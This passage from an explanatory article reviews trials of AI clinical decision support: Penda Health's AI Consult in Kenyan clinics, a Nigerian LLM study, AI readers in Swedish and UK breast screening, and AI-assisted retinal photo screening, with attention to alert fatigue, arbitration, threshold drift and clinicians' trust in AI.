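- Yellow is a bell that signals a moderate concern. The officer can open the message or ignore it.
- Red is a pop-up about a serious safety concern. The officer has to read and acknowledge it before going on, but can leave the decision as it is.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow message appeared, prompting her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

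This workflow reverses final sign-off, since the AI reviews the clinician's answer. The officer makes a plan before the AI comments, so a wrong suggestion is less likely to influence the first diagnosis. The officer also still practises the whole task at every visit. Errors can reach the patient when the check fails to correct the officer's mistake, or when a bad warning leads the officer to change a good decision.

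The AI's only information about the patient is what the officer has written, though, so it isn't an independent reader. If nobody recorded the patient's temperature, the AI can point out the omission but can't detect a fever.

An earlier version of AI Consult worked only when the officer clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had used this version. The officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of these visits. The reviewers considered the AI's advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those the officer seemed to have adopted at least part of it. The AI had reduced a risk in the officer's original notes in only 118 visits.

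This comparison may not show that officers preferred the bad advice. In about a third of the harmful cases, the AI had left out a critical diagnosis. An officer who had also left it out could appear to have followed the AI without changing anything.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the version that runs in the background. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the warnings it would have given but did not show them.

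A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know which clinicians had AI, or that the study was about AI. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards.

| Visits with an error in | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
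|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

(The percentages in the middle columns follow from the relative reductions and the number of visits it took to prevent one error, which was about 14 for treatment.)

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between two physicians rating the same visit was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement wouldn't create a difference between the groups, since the physicians didn't know which clinicians had AI.

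A bigger worry is that the raters were judging notes. Clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end compared with 490, and a fuller note may look like better care even if the patient got the same treatment. The largest improvement was in history and examination, where it is hardest to tell whether a clinician didn't ask a question or just didn't write down the answer.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda.

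Visits also took longer with AI, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits with many AI responses. The extra time is hard to reconcile with UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study that praises the tool for reducing errors without disrupting the workflow.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who get too many warnings, or too many pointless ones, start to dismiss them without reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. This was a risk at Penda. The German radiologists seldom see an alert, but when the Penda study began, about 45% of visits in the AI group "started red", meaning that the first check of at least one part of the visit came back red.

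Much of Penda's work on the tool was therefore about when to interrupt. In early tests, red warnings kept appearing for details missing from the patient's history. The requests were reasonable, but meeting them would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians took notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold while keeping red warnings for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. The developers also found that dismissing one warning could trigger another check of a half-written note, which produced another warning. They added the green checkmark because clinicians who saw nothing waited in case a warning was coming.

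Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

In the first month, the warnings changed little. Between 35% and 40% of visits were "left in red", meaning the last check still gave a red result, and the figure was about the same for clinicians who never saw the warnings. Some clinicians weren't seeing the warnings in time because the system had slowed down. Others wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

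Penda sped up the software. In March it also began coaching clinicians, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians their left-in-red rates and their rank among peers. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards.

Korom and colleagues credit the coaching and feedback. That's plausible, but the technical fixes came at nearly the same time, and the differences in diagnosis and treatment between the two periods could be due to chance. Ranking clinicians by how often their visits end without a red warning is also risky, because they can clear a warning either by giving better treatment or just by typing the text the AI checks for.

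The colours did carry some information. The physician raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46%, 35% and 21%. The error rate for the choice of tests did not vary with colour. A green checkmark is therefore far from a guarantee that the care was correct. Nobody has measured whether clinicians treat it as one, which seems an important gap because clinicians in the Jabbour experiment may have misread an AI's silence.

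### A trial that followed the patients

Four days after the first study ended, a randomised trial of almost the same tool began at all 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine, 2026). They assigned officers rather than patients because an officer who had the AI for one patient might remember its advice when treating the next. The analysis covered 9,347 patients.

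The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had AI telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event.

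| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospitalisation | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Better rating for diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Better rating for treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
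| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI in the raw counts but less common after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers. The two groups' patients were spread very differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while Pipeline had 2% and 13%. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever treated them, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was.

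The adjusted estimate is the better one, but the result deserves some caution because its direction changes with the statistical model. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that NPR reported is a decrease in the adjusted odds of failure, not in the number of patients whose treatment failed.

The estimated difference is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the AI was safe but didn't reduce treatment failure, and that any benefit is probably modest. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is instead about the better-rated decisions.

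Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the AI. But the trial was too small to detect a rare harm, and the interval for the AI's effect on the odds of death or hospitalisation runs from a 70% reduction to nearly a doubling.

The secondary results were mixed. The family physicians rated the notes of officers with AI more highly on every measure, but the researchers found no improvement in specific actions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition. Encouragingly, the AI group spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, while running the model cost four cents. However, the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the four cents doesn't include building or supporting the software.

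### Why fewer errors might not mean fewer sick patients

Most of these patients would have recovered anyway. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and only roughly 2% in each group had a treatment failure. In the first study, physician raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. So the great majority of errors, as the raters defined them, can't have led to a failure within two weeks.

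Suppose, generously, that treatment errors cause every failure, and that the AI prevents 13% of them, as in the first study. The most one could then expect is

20 failures per 1,000 patients × 0.13 = 2.6 fewer failures per 1,000

That is well inside the trial's range of 13 fewer to one more, so the trial is compatible with the AI preventing just as many errors as before. It was never likely to detect such a small change, because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. On their own planning assumptions, detecting a 13% reduction would take about 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000. (If the AI mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, the benefit could be larger than 13% and easier to detect.)

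The 14-day outcome may also miss some of the benefit. Njeri's young patient with the heart defect might have seemed well by then even if she had sent him home with a diagnosis of a cold, and treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later. Whether patients seek more care can also be a misleading measure of how well they were treated. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. People seem to like leaving with a prescription, and an officer who rightly refuses one may see the patient return with the same cough.

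Officers also disregarded many warnings. The trial's expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and found that officers had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Officers had followed none of the advice in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses followed some or all of it. The trial had no coaching or rankings to encourage use of the tool, so its conditions may have been closer to the first month of the earlier study than to the later weeks.

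Two deaths in the first study show how serious a missed warning can be. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without AI. During the visit, the software recorded red warnings about the heart and lungs but didn't show them to the clinician. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died although the software had produced red warnings recommending oxygen. This was in the early weeks, when the warnings didn't display reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

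Wrong warnings are a less likely explanation, because the panel rated 92% of the red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But safe advice isn't always useful, and Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

Finally, the control group may also have learned from the AI, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics, and one clinician in the first study described a "ripple effect on non users". Some control officers had probably used AI Consult themselves only days before the trial. If the trial assigned officers without regard to their group in the first study, about half of those who took part in both would have switched groups or lost access. The effect probably wasn't strong, though, because in the first study the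 share of visits that started red stayed at 45% to 50% among clinicians without the tool.

Failures were so rare that this alone could explain why the trial found no clear benefit, but that doesn't mean there was one.

### Better notes, or better care?

A study in Nigeria suggests that some of the improvement may be limited to what clinicians write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. The health worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after a language model criticised it. A physician examined and treated the same patient, then compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

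The health workers changed the prescription for 54% of the 660 patients and said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in only about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a needed medicine, but health workers ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless. Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection showed that the AI's advice didn't help health workers identify more of the patients with these conditions.

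Academic physicians who only read the notes of 59 selected patients judged that the AI had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw a reduction of four points, which could be chance. Abaluck and colleagues criticise the first Penda study for relying on this kind of retrospective review, because a reader of the notes can't know what the clinician failed to notice or write down.

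The academic physicians may have been right, however. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more treatment. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the physicians in the clinic may have known which patients were unlikely to keep taking the pills. The Nigerian health workers also had less training than Kenyan clinical officers and were seeing many patients they would normally refer. The AI commented on every plan, averaging 3.75 recommendations per patient, whereas AI Consult is designed to interrupt only for serious problems.

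Jonathan Chen, an outside expert at Stanford University, told NPR that the Kenyan trial was important because it went beyond simulated tests, but he was most excited about AI giving more people access to care. Another outside expert, Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital, warned that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continuing oversight. Mateen expects an incremental benefit and is working to bring the tool to other countries.

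### Do clinicians learn, or wait to be corrected?

In the first study, the share of visits that started red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI, while it stayed roughly level among those without. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the warnings. If clinicians had become less careful because they knew the AI would catch their mistakes, first drafts should have got worse and more visits should have started red.

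The fall in the share of first checks that were red is decent evidence that clinicians did not become careless with their first drafts, at least over 11 weeks. The share also fell for the history itself, so the improvement wasn't only due to early warnings about the history, which could have improved the diagnosis later in the same visit without teaching the clinician anything. It is less clear what the clinicians learned. Because the AI did the checking, they may have become better at medicine or just better at writing notes that pass its checks. Mistakes that the AI never flags could have become more common without affecting the figure.

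The Nigerian results give more reason to worry about dependence. Health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Health workers who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones may not learn much from them.

Pedersen and colleagues took the AI away from endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics and then tested them. Neither Penda study did this, but the switch from one study to the next may have created such a test by accident. Within the trial's control group, researchers could compare the notes of officers who had just lost the AI with the notes of those who hadn't had it in the first study. Worse notes from the officers who had lost it would suggest dependence, and better notes would suggest learning. The control group had 51 officers, so the comparison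 could reveal only a large difference.

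## Sweden and the UK: AI that assigns readers, and AI that is one of them

Penda's AI gives a clinical officer a second opinion they would not otherwise have. European breast screening already provides a second opinion by having two radiologists read each mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. Germany's PRAIM study kept both readers and added alerts. Researchers in Sweden and the UK have tested ways to manage with fewer readings by radiologists, either by having AI decide which mammograms need a second radiologist or by using AI as the second reader.

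### How MASAI assigned the readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

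| Score | Risk | Radiologists | AI marks on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Low | One | No |
| 8 to 9 | Intermediate | One | Yes |
| 10 | High | Two | Yes |
| 10H (9.8 or above) | Extra high | Two, with instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm | Yes |

The software was set to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% got a 10, the score that called for two readers. More than nine in ten women in the AI group therefore had one reader instead of two.

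Radiologists could see the AI's score for how suspicious the whole examination was before they opened the images. The AI's marks, which circled suspicious spots, stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading, so radiologists searched the images without knowing where the AI had found something.

Radiologists always made the final decision, and they didn't simply follow the scores. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high band. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the results.

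### More cancers from fewer readings

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues then reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Interval cancers should become more common if removing a reader makes screening less safe.

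| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

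(The numbers of interval cancers follow from the published rates.)

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. Similarly, AI in Denmark's capital region raised detection by about one cancer per 1,000 women and cut reading by a third, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

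The final Swedish gain was larger than the interim one. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, 6.1 cancers per 1,000 were detected with AI and 5.1 without. For the overall increase to reach 29%, the detection rate among the last 26,000 or so women must have been roughly 60% higher with AI than without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the AI and to trust it more. They may be right, but the later figures are based on only about 150 cancers, so the change could be due to chance.

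Sensitivity in this trial means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers:

338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%, and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

About two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from fewer interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so without AI, most of the extra ones would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, and finding them early may help those women, but others might never have caused any trouble.

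The types of cancer give mixed evidence on this. Low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless, was equally rare in both groups (three cases each). Radiologists also found 16 triple-negative cancers with AI and six without. But among invasive cancers the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, which rose from 67 to 100. If the AI brought diagnoses forward, the next round of screening should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

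### What non-inferiority shows

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. In MASAI the margin was 20%, so the trial would succeed if it could rule out an interval cancer rate at least 20% higher with AI.

The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial succeeded, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

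Per 100,000 women screened, double reading would leave about 176 interval cancers and AI-supported screening an estimated 155. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 62 fewer with AI to 32 more, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), but they present these comparisons as descriptive, and the numbers are small.

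This is still a valuable result for a programme short of radiologists. Halving the reading would be worthwhile even if interval cancers stayed the same, so the programme mainly needs to know that they don't rise much.

### Several changes in one trial

The MASAI trial cannot show which part of its design produced the benefit. The AI group had fewer readers than the control group, and those readers also saw scores and marks on the images and were told to recall nearly everyone in the top band. If the last three differences are grouped as "AI information", there were four possible combinations of reader numbers and AI information, and the trial tested only two, one with both changes and one with neither.

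| | No AI information | Scores and marks |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for everyone | Control group | Not tested |
| Two readers only for high scores | Not tested | AI group |

The trial found 76 more cancers, but that total combines the effect of the scores and marks with the effect of removing the second reader. The scores and marks could have helped radiologists find 100 more cancers, with 24 lost by removing the second reader. They could also have added 76, with none lost. In the first case, a hospital that can afford two readers should keep them. In the second, a second reading would waste radiologists' time.

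The scores themselves were meant to change how radiologists read, which Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know cancer is unlikely and look harder when they know it is likely. This relies on the same effect that made radiologists in the Evans experiment miss more cancers when cancers were rare. The risk is that a woman whose cancer gets a low score has only one reader, who expects to find nothing and has no marks to consult.

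Some outside evidence suggests that the information matters most. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every mammogram with AI support. Cancer detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, a gain similar to MASAI's for women of the same age, but the workload did not fall. However, the study used earlier patients for comparison rather than a randomised group.

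### AI as an independent reader

In the other design, the AI makes its own decision about every mammogram and a radiologist makes another, neither having seen the other's. If both see nothing suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where one or more people look again and decide. (Some UK centres also arbitrate when both readers want to recall the woman.)

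Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system this way in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, using past mammograms from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. They counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including those found at the next screening three years later. By that demanding standard, the AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%. Specificity was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the reader.

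The AI flagged a quarter of the women who later had an interval cancer, but that overstates how many cancers it found. It had marked the precise location of the cancer in only 58% of the flagged cases, or about one in seven of all interval cancers.

Kelly and colleagues then simulated replacing the second reader. They assumed that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary reads.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
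|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reads | 249,916 | 133,943 |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Total work, in ordinary reads | 288,616 | 195,983 |

In the simulation, replacing half of the readers with AI saved 32% of the work rather than 50%, because the AI disagreed with people more often than they disagreed with each other. About 9,000 women also still needed two human readers because the AI couldn't process their images. Together, the human reader and the AI flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two human readers had flagged. Cancer detection was 17.7% higher, but the simulation couldn't show what arbitrators would have done with the extra flags.

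### What the arbitrators did

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) added the missing arbitration step in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Using data from 45,602 of the women, from two London centres, they had 22 experienced readers work in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. Some cases came from the original pair of human readers, and the rest came from the first human reader paired with the AI.

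| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

(The 100% is true by definition, since the original screening could find only cancers that one of its readers had flagged.)

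Before arbitration, the pair with the AI had flagged about 124 cancers that the original screening missed, compared with 51 for the two humans. Arbitration reduced these to 31 and 21, so most of the potential early detection was lost. Overall detection was 7.8 per 1,000 with AI and 7.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Using AI as the second reader was non-inferior and saved about 40% of reading time.

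The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or soon would. We can't attribute all of these decisions to bias against the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was recorded, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who dismissed the marked spot as harmless was right about that spot. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. Those decisions are harder to excuse, though the signs of cancer may have been very faint.

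The readers had reasons to doubt the AI. It drew boxes without a score or explanation, and it didn't compare the images with earlier mammograms, which three-quarters of these 93 women had. Of the 8,732 cases, 8,148 involved no cancer, so scepticism was usually right. The readers also knew that the cases were old and that no patient depended on their answers.

The amount of extra work depended heavily on local arbitration rules. The AI increased arbitrations by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall.

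### ScreenTrustCAD: the same doubts with real patients

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study that used AI as a reader in live screening of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists and an AI made by Lunit read each mammogram without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the case, with access to the AI's findings, and decided whether to recall the woman.

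As every woman had all three readings, Dembrower and colleagues could work out what any combination of readers would have found.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 4,104 | 4,972 | 6,002 |
| Recalled after discussion | 1,629 | 1,556 | 1,716 |
| Cancer found | 250 | 261 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). The radiologist with AI also flagged 21% more women, but radiologists dismissed so many of the flags in discussion that recalls fell by 4%.

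In the discussions, the radiologists were much less likely to recall a woman when the flag came from the AI than when it came from a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a follow-up analysis in which they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist.

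The 22% partly reflects how selective they were, since they presumably recalled only the most convincing of the AI's findings. A fairer comparison counts cancers per flag:

- AI only: 4.6% × 22% = about 10 cancers per 1,000 flags
- one radiologist only: 14.2% × 3.4% = about 5 cancers per 1,000 flags

Even after so many dismissals, a flag from the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis twice as often as a flag from one radiologist alone. Some of the women whose flags were dismissed may also have had cancer, but they had no further tests at the time.

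Part of the reluctance comes from the study's design. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the people in the discussion knew that two colleagues had looked at it and seen nothing. If AI had replaced one of the radiologists, only one colleague would have cleared it. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the AI look less useful than it would be.

Unlike MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD had no separate groups in which to compare interval cancers, because all the women had the same three readers. The detection gains, 4% in ScreenTrustCAD and 29% in MASAI, aren't directly comparable because the studies used different software. Hernström and colleagues suggest the gap may also reflect when radiologists saw the AI's information, which was during reading in MASAI but only at the discussion in ScreenTrustCAD. Withholding the AI's findings until the discussion keeps the radiologist's reading independent,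 but it also means the AI can't help the radiologist notice something during that reading.

### A threshold that stopped fitting

An AI reader produces a score and recommends a recall if the score is above a threshold that people have to choose. Kelly and colleagues set that threshold for two London screening services using images mostly from 2016. In the winter of 2023–24, they ran the system at the services' 12 sites on 9,266 women's mammograms as they came in. The AI's results did not affect anyone's care.

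| Share of women flagged | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's flag rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After about two weeks they raised the AI's threshold for flagging, which brought the rate down to that limit at the first service but left it well above the limit at the second.

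At service 2's original setting, the AI and the first reader would have disagreed about at least 7% of women (12.3% minus 5.3%). That is a heavy load for arbitrators, since the UK services that arbitrated only disagreements had been sending 3% to 4% of women to arbitration.

When Kelly and colleagues ranked breasts by the AI's scores, it separated cancer from healthy tissue as well as before. But if scores drift upwards for everyone, more healthy women exceed a fixed threshold. One likely cause of the drift was newer X-ray equipment. Even in the older data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on the older model. The mix of patients had also changed, and the human readers had become less likely to recall women, which widened the gap.

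Too many recalls are easy to notice. If the scores had drifted downwards instead, the AI would have recalled fewer women, which might have looked like an improvement until interval cancers began to appear over the next three years. The London services found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women, too few to show quickly whether the AI was missing too many. A service would probably need to test the AI on known cancers imaged on its current machines, both regularly and whenever it changes the equipment or software.

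### When the second reader sees the first reader's marks

The case for an independent AI reader fails if the human reader sees the AI's answer first. Sossavi and colleagues deliberately used this arrangement in an experiment with mammograms from 220 women. The software made the AI's boxes and the radiologists' boxes look alike, and the second readers learned who had drawn them in a random half of the cases.

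The second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they were told who had read first, and in 13.6% when they weren't. Independent readings couldn't have produced this difference, because a reader who never sees the first opinion can't react to its source.

The second readers missed 62% of the cancers that the first reader had missed, but only 4% of those that the first reader had marked. Some of that gap would exist without the boxes, since a faint cancer is hard for any reader to see. The experiment had no group that read without boxes, so it doesn't show how much of the gap they caused.

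Second readers dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all of them marked by the AI. In six of these cases the reader didn't know the mark was the AI's, so suspicion of machines can't be the whole explanation. The AI also made more false marks, and a reader who has just dismissed several may be too quick to dismiss the next. Readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses, which look more like cancer.

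If readers will see the first opinion anyway, telling them it came from an AI takes little effort and, on this evidence, is worth doing. Hiding that opinion until they have recorded their own would better protect their independence.

### Mistakes that never reach arbitration

Arbitration happens only when the AI and the human reader disagree, so even a good arbitrator cannot catch a disease that both of them miss.

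Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, measured the consequences using 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had each labelled the photographs without seeing the AI's results. The researchers afterwards treated the AI and one specialist as the two readers and used another specialist's label to settle any disagreement, which amounts to a majority vote of three. This scheme needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 for the same scheme with only human readers.

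| Disease | AI false alarms corrected | AI misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 64% to 94% | 3% to 30% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 90% to 97% | 46% to 54% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 99.6% to 100% | 0 or 1 of 2 |

(The ranges cover the different pairs of specialists.)

In a majority vote, the two specialists must both be right to reverse the AI:

P(AI's error corrected) = P(both specialists are right, given that the AI is wrong)

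The two human readers were nearly always right about healthy eyes, so most false alarms disappeared. Early macular degeneration is subtler, and they often missed the same cases as the AI. If each reader recognised 50% of the cases the AI had missed, and their errors were independent, both would be right, and so outvote the AI, in 25% of those cases. If their errors overlapped completely, they would correct 50%, but no voting rule could catch the rest because all three would have missed them.

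The choice of specialists mattered as much as the AI. About 14.2% of the photographs showed macular degeneration, but one specialist diagnosed it in only 7.8%, another in 12.5% and the third in 17.4%. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 92.9%. Paired with the two more cautious specialists it fell to 84.2%, because they outvoted it when it was right. With the two who diagnosed the disease most often, it rose to 95.0%. A service that adds an AI reader should therefore look at its human readers' habits before it chooses the AI's threshold. (The threshold had slipped here too. Its target was 99% sensitivity.)

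The arbitrations were simulated. A real arbitrator would see that two readers disagreed and look again, which might catch some missed cases or, as in London, overrule more of the AI's correct flags. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, work for VUNO, which makes the software.

The study also could not detect errors that all three specialists made, because it treated any label they agreed on as correct. If all three missed a disease, the eye counted as healthy, and an AI that missed it too got credit for a right answer.

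In breast screening, such cases eventually come to light because the women develop symptoms or have another mammogram. In the study by Warren and colleagues, neither the first human reader nor the AI had flagged 92 of the 136 interval cancers, so no arbitrator saw them. Some would have been invisible to anyone, but only a reader, human or machine, that makes different mistakes could have caught the rest.

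## Dividing the work: AI takes the history, or closes some cases alone

In the Swedish and UK designs, at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI should often do separate parts of the work, an approach called "role separation", according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists who read alongside an AI sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes discount its correct findings.

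Jia and colleagues make a similar argument about workload. Checking the AI on every case gives the clinician an extra task and can save very little time. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which AI cut chest X-ray reading time by 1.5 seconds per examination, and only when the AI had found nothing.

When the AI wrongly calls a scan normal, a radiologist who reviews it might notice the mistake, but that chance is lost if the AI closes the case alone. Dividing the work can therefore be better than working jointly only if it prevents enough false alarms, or if clinicians do more good with the time it frees.

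A hospital can divide the work by task, so that the AI and a clinician each do part of the job for every patient, or by case, so that the AI deals with some patients alone.

### An AI that interviews the patient

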